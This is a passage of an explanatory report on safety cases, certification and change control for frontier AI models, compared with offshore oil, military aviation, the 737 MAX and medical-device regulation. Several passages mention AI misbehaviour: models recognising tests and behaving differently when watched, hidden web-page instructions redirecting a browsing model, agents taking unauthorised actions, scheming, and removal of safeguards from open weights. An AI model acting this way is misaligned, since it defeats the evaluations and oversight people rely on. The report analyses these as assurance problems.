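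Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, and the first five deal with the environment, the requirements and the hazards. These five are hard to carry out for a general-purpose model because nobody knows where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications in detail. This would suit a certifier assessing a hospital's note-taking tool, but it helps less with a public chatbot, because its most dangerous users will choose applications that nobody listed. Nuclear engineers handle a similar problem by designing for the worst credible event, such as the largest credible tsunami, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list enough such events for AI.

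### Where the contrast is overstated

Ordinary software is less tidy than the table suggests. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Testing cannot directly establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need, and meeting DO-178C's objectives does not translate into a failure rate. Confidence in the standard rests largely on its record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks software against its safety requirements. The failures that did occur came from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, such as the single faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

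Conventional software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Engineers had programmed that behaviour deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. A model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and investigators cannot read its weights the way they read code.

Lee and colleagues concede that older safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift, but think AI differs in where and when the uncertainty arises. Repair is another difference. An engineer who finds a fault in aircraft software can change a few lines and use the trace records to see which tests to repeat. Training a fault out of a model changes weights that also produce the rest of its behaviour, so the developer cannot be sure which earlier results still hold.

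### Certificates for products, processes and organisations

A developer that cannot get a certificate for its model can still get one for something nearby.

| What the assessor examines | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A Common Criteria certificate for one version of an operating system | Whether the security target lists the right threats |
| A process | A SOC 2 report on how a company controls access to its servers | Whether those controls prevent the harm in question |
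| An organisation | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a company's management of AI | Whether any particular model is safe |

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company chooses which activities its management system will cover, sets its own risk criteria, assesses the impact of its AI systems and selects controls. An outside auditor checks that the management system meets the standard and that the company follows it, and normally returns every year. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it held such a certificate, and 19 months later it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A well-run management system can make such a gap less likely and help a company find it, but the certificate does not show that every safeguard works.

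SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession and leads to an auditor's report, not a certificate. The auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Because the audit examines how the company protects its systems and its customers' data, a company could pass with no exceptions even if the model it sells helps amateurs attack power stations.

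Both can still support smaller claims in a safety case. If a case assumes that nobody will steal the model's weights, a Type 2 report is useful evidence when it covers the servers that hold them, but not when it covers only the billing system. The reviewer therefore has to read the report's scope.

### What can change after the assessment

Lee and colleagues note that aircraft software stays frozen after certification. A frontier developer, by contrast, may change its product every week, and some changes come from outside the company.

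Changing a model's weights makes most of the evidence less reliable, because nearly every test was run on the old weights. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a practice attack that the earlier one never had. For updates, Lee and colleagues propose an argument that relies partly on finding no statistically significant decline from the previous version. Like the non-significant result in the laboratory trial with beginners, such a finding doesn't rule out a real difference. If the old version fails 3 of 300 safety tests and the new one fails 8, the difference is not statistically significant, although the true failure rate may have more than doubled.

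Giving a model new tools changes the effects its answers can have, even though its weights stay the same. For example, a model that could only describe an attack may become able to carry it out.

Longer runs give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one such action is about 1 per cent over 100 steps and about 39 per cent over 5,000. An assurance case based on short tasks therefore provides little evidence about an agent working overnight, even if the model is identical.

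A new attack can invalidate a claim even if the product has not changed. Common Criteria certificates have the same weakness, since a researcher may find a flaw in a product the day after it is certified. The vendor usually repairs the flaw, but the laboratory has not examined the repaired version.

Open release, in which a developer publishes the weights, is the most drastic change because nobody can reverse it. Users can remove the filters and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot ban them or see what they do. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft after withdrawing its certificate, but copies of a model that lost its certificate would keep running on other people's computers. The assurance case for an open release therefore has to rest almost entirely on what the model cannot do, even after further training and with tools that do not exist yet.

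A further problem for companies that build on someone else's model is that the supplier may update it without notice, as Lee and colleagues warn. A certified recruitment tool could then change even though its maker had done nothing. The maker should at least insist on a fixed model version and advance notice of any replacement.

### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case stays connected to the running system, and its owner revises it as new data come in. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) says that a traditional case can become obsolete during operation and that updating it by hand takes extra work. A dynamic case is meant to catch what *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) calls practical drift, a gradual departure from the approved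 level of risk.

Cârlan and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to frontier AI and tried it on a cyber safety case. Lee and colleagues describe the method as partly automating revision of the case with two devices. Checkable safety arguments link claims to the state of the AI system so that software can check them. For example, if a case includes the claim that a model has no internet access, a program can read the deployment settings and flag the claim when they change. Safety performance indicators link claims to live measurements. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, already requires such indicators.

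Suppose a developer claims that at most 1 per cent of serious attempts get past its safeguards, and checks this with 300 independent automated attacks a week. At that rate, about three should succeed each week. If the developer reopens the claim whenever eight or more succeed, it will average less than one false alarm a year. If the true rate rises to 3 per cent, eight or more will succeed in about two weeks out of three, so the developer will usually notice within a fortnight. A lower threshold would catch the rise sooner but would cause more false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

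Some schemes treat the claim as refuted once the threshold is crossed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead uses the evidence to raise or lower confidence in the claim. This wastes less information, but it lets a developer continue as confidence falls, unless someone has set a minimum in advance.

The automated links only cover what someone thought to measure, and the weekly attacks above would miss any technique that the attacking program does not use. Software also can't judge whether a new tool undermines an argument about biology. A sensible rule would let software suspend a claim but require a person to restore it. Otherwise software could change the case and put the claim back in force without anyone having accepted the new version.

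### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to certify a product that its maker intends to change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025 and kept the plan's three parts:

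- The description of modifications specifies each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce the change, including the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

For example, the maker of software that assesses skin lesions might plan to retrain it on images from more cameras. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without a new submission. If it fails, or the maker departs from the plan, releasing it would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction. FDA Law Blog (2025) notes that the FDA recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test.

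For the riskiest class of devices, the FDA must also refuse a plan if the maker's quality controls do not meet the agency's rules. Assessing the organisation is useful here because it gives the regulator a reason to trust the maker with small changes, although it does not show that the device is safe.

A frontier developer could plan some changes in the same way, such as a stricter filter or a longer time limit for a narrow task. It could not plan for another large round of reinforcement learning, because it doesn't know which abilities will emerge and so can't write a test for each one.

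The EU's Code of Practice relies on reassessment instead of advance approval. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computing power while the model runs, and near misses involving a similar model. If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the changed model goes on the market. For anything else, such as a newly discovered attack, it only has to act within a "reasonable amount of time", which could be too slow for an attack that spreads in a day.

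Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Each report must describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. This description resembles the first part of an FDA plan, but the AI Office does not approve it, and the Code does not require pass marks.

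"Similarly safe or safer" models are exempt from the six-monthly updates, and the company need not publish a summary of the reports on them. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of Claude at once. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has few specific duties left for the smaller two. The exemption is reasonable for dangerous abilities, which the largest model is likely to have first, but less so for safeguards, because a smaller model may be easier to trick.

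The FDA has a better rule for comparisons than the Code. A company can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device was modified under a change plan, the company must compare its device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later submission. This prevents small changes from building up from one reference to the next without outside review, which the Code allows.

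### A certified model gains a browser

Suppose an independent body has certified version 1.2, the invented model from the earlier risk calculation, for use as a text-only chatbot. The developer then leaves the weights unchanged but adds a browser that lets the model open web pages, log in to sites and fill in forms.

| Claim | Status with the browser | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights on sale are the ones the body assessed | Survives | A check that the files match |
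| Nobody can steal the weights | Survives if the browser runs on separate machines | A review of the new connections |
| Account bans slow attackers down | Probably survives | Logs that include the browser's actions |
| The model rarely gives useful help with an attack | Needs new evidence | Red-team attempts that use the browser |
| The filters check everything the model reads and produces | False as written | Filters for web pages and actions, with tests of both |
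| Hidden instructions on web pages rarely redirect the model | Missing from the old case | Repeated attacks, with the assumed number of attempts |
| The model does only what the user authorised | Missing from the old case | Trials with realistic logins and payments |
| Expected attacks stay at or below 0.05 a year | Unsupported for now | A new estimate based on the other results |

The last claim could fail even if the safeguards work as well as before. The old estimate of 0.02 attacks a year assumed that 1 in 1,000 of the attempts that got past the safeguards caused the harm. If the browser helps attackers enough to raise that share to 1 in 300, the estimate rises to about 0.067 and exceeds the limit. The estimate reaches the limit at 1 in 400, only two and a half times the old share, and the developer knew less about this input than about any other.

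The assessor would also need private test questions and convincing practice websites to test the model with the browser switched on. If the assessor reused the old tests, the model might look up the answers, or discover that a company in a test scenario does not exist and conclude that it is being tested.

The certificate should stay valid for the text-only version, because that product has not changed. It should not cover the browser version until the body has assessed it. If the developer gives every user the browser, it no longer sells the certified product, and the certificate should lapse that day. The developer could avoid this by keeping the text-only version on sale and offering the browser version to a small group, with a clear notice that this version is uncertified.

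Common Criteria would probably lead to the same result. Its certification bodies can extend a certificate to a new version after a minor change, but a major change needs a new evaluation. A browser gives attackers a route that the old security target did not cover. The EU Code would require a full assessment before release, but the developer would carry it out and decide whether the browser was safe enough.

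With an approved change plan, the developer might have been able to add a more limited browser without a new certificate. The plan could have allowed the model to read pages from 500 listed sites, without logging in or submitting anything, if it stayed within agreed limits on following hidden instructions and giving harmful help. Listing only "web access" in the plan would have been too vague to test.

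## The record of safety cases and delegated certification in other industries

Reassessing a changed product is worthwhile only if assessment makes accidents less likely. Other industries have used safety cases and outside assessors for decades but have seldom measured their effect. One of the few serious attempts to do so followed a fire on an oil platform.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

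On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Gas escaped and exploded, the fire ruptured pipelines from neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found in 1990 that the operator had not enforced its own system for handing over unfinished work, and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal this. He recommended that every operator write a safety case, and that oversight move from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

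The 1992 regulations made safety cases compulsory. From the end of November 1995, it was an offence to operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its case. Baily (1996), an HSE inspector, reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by that date and refused none.

HSE never formally used its power to refuse a safety case, but that power changed what companies did. HSE accepted many cases only after the operator had promised major improvements. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives examples. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. After HSE found that the owner of a drilling rig had neither shown the risks to be tolerable nor committed to upgrades, the owner withdrew its case and stopped offering the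 rig for work in the UK.

Thirteen safety cases in the evaluation estimated the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across these installations fall from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent.

This is a forecast, not a count of lives saved. The operators and their contractors calculated the risks, and some of the improvements were still to come. HSE picked these cases because they contained usable data, and did not test whether they represented the industry. Three old platforms account for 82 per cent of the reduction, and the published figures imply a fall of only about half for the other ten together. The evaluation had no comparison group without safety cases, and HSE thought other causes had very probably contributed, such as commercial modernisation and repairs that companies had begun after the fire. A year later, Baily described the 70 per cent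 reduction as already achieved by the regime, which the evaluation does not support.

Aberdeen University surveyed managers and workers for HSE. Of the 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the others gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Among 1,102 workers, 72 per cent felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. But nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence of the quality of the cases.

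The regime probably reduced risk, though nobody can say by how much. By March 1995, HSE had sent companies 588 written notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance, and companies had resolved 545 of them. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations. New regulations replaced them in 2006, but HSE still requires a safety case for every installation.

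### Why better evidence is hard to get

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. All three work on safety assurance at the University of York, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. The main earlier study, published by NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, as Buhl and colleagues note, but people who have spent months writing a safety case are likely to think it was useful.

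A controlled experiment on safety cases would be very expensive, because a company would have to assure the same product twice. Serious accidents are also rare, and companies keep most of their safety cases confidential. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that a safety case always has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work. A more useful question is therefore whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and for which systems.

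One proposed study would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed table of hazards, and the usual DO-178C records. Researchers would first assess how well the engineers understood how their software could contribute to an accident, then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for an ordinary wheel-braking system but would reduce events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, safety cases should be especially useful for frontier models, which are less familiar than either. However, a frontier model is usually obsolete long before five years of events could be counted.

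### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. Successive modifications to the aircraft had created this hazard decades earlier.

BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet under a contract with the Ministry of Defence, which accepted it the year before the crash. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230, and had not told the ministry how much was unfinished. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had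 flown for 30 years.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave as calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and virtually worthless as a safety tool. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that his review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. He mainly criticized how the companies and the ministry had produced this particular safety case. He thought a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to find the fault, and the engineers had listed the relevant hazard.

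The first check failed because people assumed the aircraft was safe, which gave them a reason not to examine the open hazards. QinetiQ's review should have caught this but also failed. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases, written mainly by people who knew the aircraft rather than by contractors. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also called for an independent military airworthiness regulator, which the ministry set up in 2010.

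### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator with the power to refuse approval can also fail if it doesn't know what it is approving. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, having delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

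Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not share this test result with the FAA.

The scope of the review was also too narrow. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international team of aviation authorities found in 2019 that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The chatbot developer in the earlier example would make the same mistake if it tested its new browser without reconsidering the rest of the case.

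Both problems were harder to correct because the employees who represented the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey cited by the committee, about four in ten of these employees reported undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who may act for it. The FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings about that feature. This is a good rule because it makes someone outside the company check the kind of assumption that failed.

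### The PIP breast implants

An assessor can be a separate company and still see too little of a manufacturer's work to catch fraud. PIP, a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

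The European Court of Justice set out the facts in its 2017 ruling on a German patient's case against TÜV. TÜV, the notified body, had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It had not inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. But the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong.

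The assessment therefore failed because TÜV had too little access and its scope was limited mostly to procedures. PIP did deceive TÜV, as TÜV says, but an assessor that announces every visit gives a dishonest company time to hide the evidence that would justify a closer look. EU law now requires notified bodies to test samples and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, although fraud could still continue for years between those visits.

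### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks regulators can pick up this confirmation bias from the people who present the case, and that it would be a problem even with honest companies and full access.

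She proposes looking for ways the system could cause harm instead. In the method she developed, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers define the accidents they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, and ask how each control action could be dangerous. An action can be missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. On the village footbridge, for example, the warden might fail to close the bridge in icy weather, close it while people are halfway across, or reopen it too early. Engineers then work out what could cause each mistake and change the design to prevent it.

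Assurance researchers accept part of the criticism. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main complaints about assurance cases, along with poor guidance, dependence on the regulatory culture and difficulty expressing uncertainty. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

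Others doubt that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf did not suffer badly from it. This is now a poor defence, because the delegated system failed too in the case of the 737 MAX. A message in a similar thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, makes a better argument. Its author knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors, and saw no systematic bias in how either group approached it.

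The two methods are also compatible, because a safety case needs a list of hazards and Leveson's method is a good way to produce one. Somebody must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and give a reason that others can check. Looking for hazards doesn't remove bias either. Boeing identified the right failure but relied on a comforting assumption about pilots.

The usual remedy is independent challenge, where someone with no stake in approval tries to defeat the argument. QinetiQ was supposed to do this for the Nimrod. Challenge works only if the challenger reads the evidence, has enough time, and can report objections to someone who can stop the project. Offshore regulation has added a check on the equipment itself. According to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, an independent and competent person has had to verify the safety-critical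 parts of an installation since 1996.

### Greenblatt's objection to safety cases for AI

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes an argument about AI companies that resembles Leveson's. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he says that writing a safety case leads researchers to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He expects the effect to be worse because a company would very probably continue even if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the case to make it look good.

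He also doubts that companies could write good safety cases in time. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), he argues that known methods would struggle to rule out scheming by very capable models. He also thinks no company is likely to secure its models against the most capable states within four years without a severe loss of productivity.

Greenblatt would have companies publish a risk report instead. It would collect evidence for and against serious danger, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would review the report and its redactions, and say whether they had seen enough information.

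Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly. They call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made. They want developers to assess risk from the first design onward and build the safety case from that assessment, so that it would already contain the evidence Greenblatt wants. They add that safety engineers have debated the same issue for years.

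This is a good description of how to write a safety case, but it only partly answers Greenblatt's objection, which is about what companies will do in practice. BAE and the Ministry of Defence also had a recognised method for managing hazards, and they still produced a paperwork exercise because those involved thought they already knew the answer. Although a better method helps honest authors more, it doesn't give companies a reason to use it well when they are under pressure to release a model.

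Greenblatt acknowledges that risk reports have their own weakness. If a company only has to report what it knows, "no compelling evidence of risk" can sound like permission to continue, and it can avoid looking for such evidence. With a safety case, the same lack of evidence counts against the company. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but doubts that a failed safety case would be enough to make anyone act.

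The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that Joshua Clymer, who led an influential paper on AI safety cases, thinks most of their value comes from making researchers think more clearly. Working on them led him to consider whether a fault too rare to appear in tests might spread from one copy of a model to all the others. Yet he also prefers risk reports for now because they are less work and more politically realistic. Greenblatt thinks developers should plausibly try to write a safety case and include it in the risk report for others to criticise.

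Including a safety case in a broader report seems better than using either document alone. The safety case would keep the burden of proof on the developer, and the rest of the report would include evidence that does not fit the argument. OpenAI's dissenting reports partly serve this purpose, but an insider writes them and the public may never see them.

### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

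The failures suggest questions that an assessor could ask an AI developer now, without waiting for new science.

| Failure | Link that broke | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | An assumption of safety, and a reviewer who did not read the evidence | Which hazards are still open, and who outside the team has examined them? |
| 737 MAX | Assumptions, scope and incentives | Which results contradict an assumption in the case, and what has changed since the review? |
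| PIP | Access and scope | When did an assessor last choose which records to see, without warning? |

Work on a safety case should also continue after acceptance. Baily warned in 1996 that people tended to treat acceptance as the end of a project, partly because the consultants who had helped write the cases then left. The documents were often too complex for offshore workers to use, and practice could easily drift from what the operator had promised. An AI company could have the same problem if a specialist team writes the safety case and the engineers who later change the model never read it.

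Offshore operators could check their estimates against records of fires, leaks and ship collisions. AI developers have incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which are useful for finding weak safeguards, but no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Barrell, then head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to gaps in regulation, which would be far too late for the worst risks from AI. Attackers also search for weaknesses, unlike leaking gas, so even a good accident record would be less useful for predicting future misuse.

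AI assessors will also have less time than offshore assessors had. The thirteen installations in HSE's study had started up between 1968 and 1993, and their operators had until late 1995 to get a case accepted. Spending two years on a platform that will stand for decades is reasonable, but a frontier model has usually been superseded several times within two years of its release. AI assessors will need to reuse arguments about safeguards and company controls that change slowly, and concentrate new work on what differs between models.

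The power to refuse approval may be the hardest part to transfer to AI, because it depends more on politics than on engineering. The rig owner who could not satisfy HSE had to take the rig elsewhere, whereas assessors embedded with an AI developer may write a critical report but cannot stop the release.
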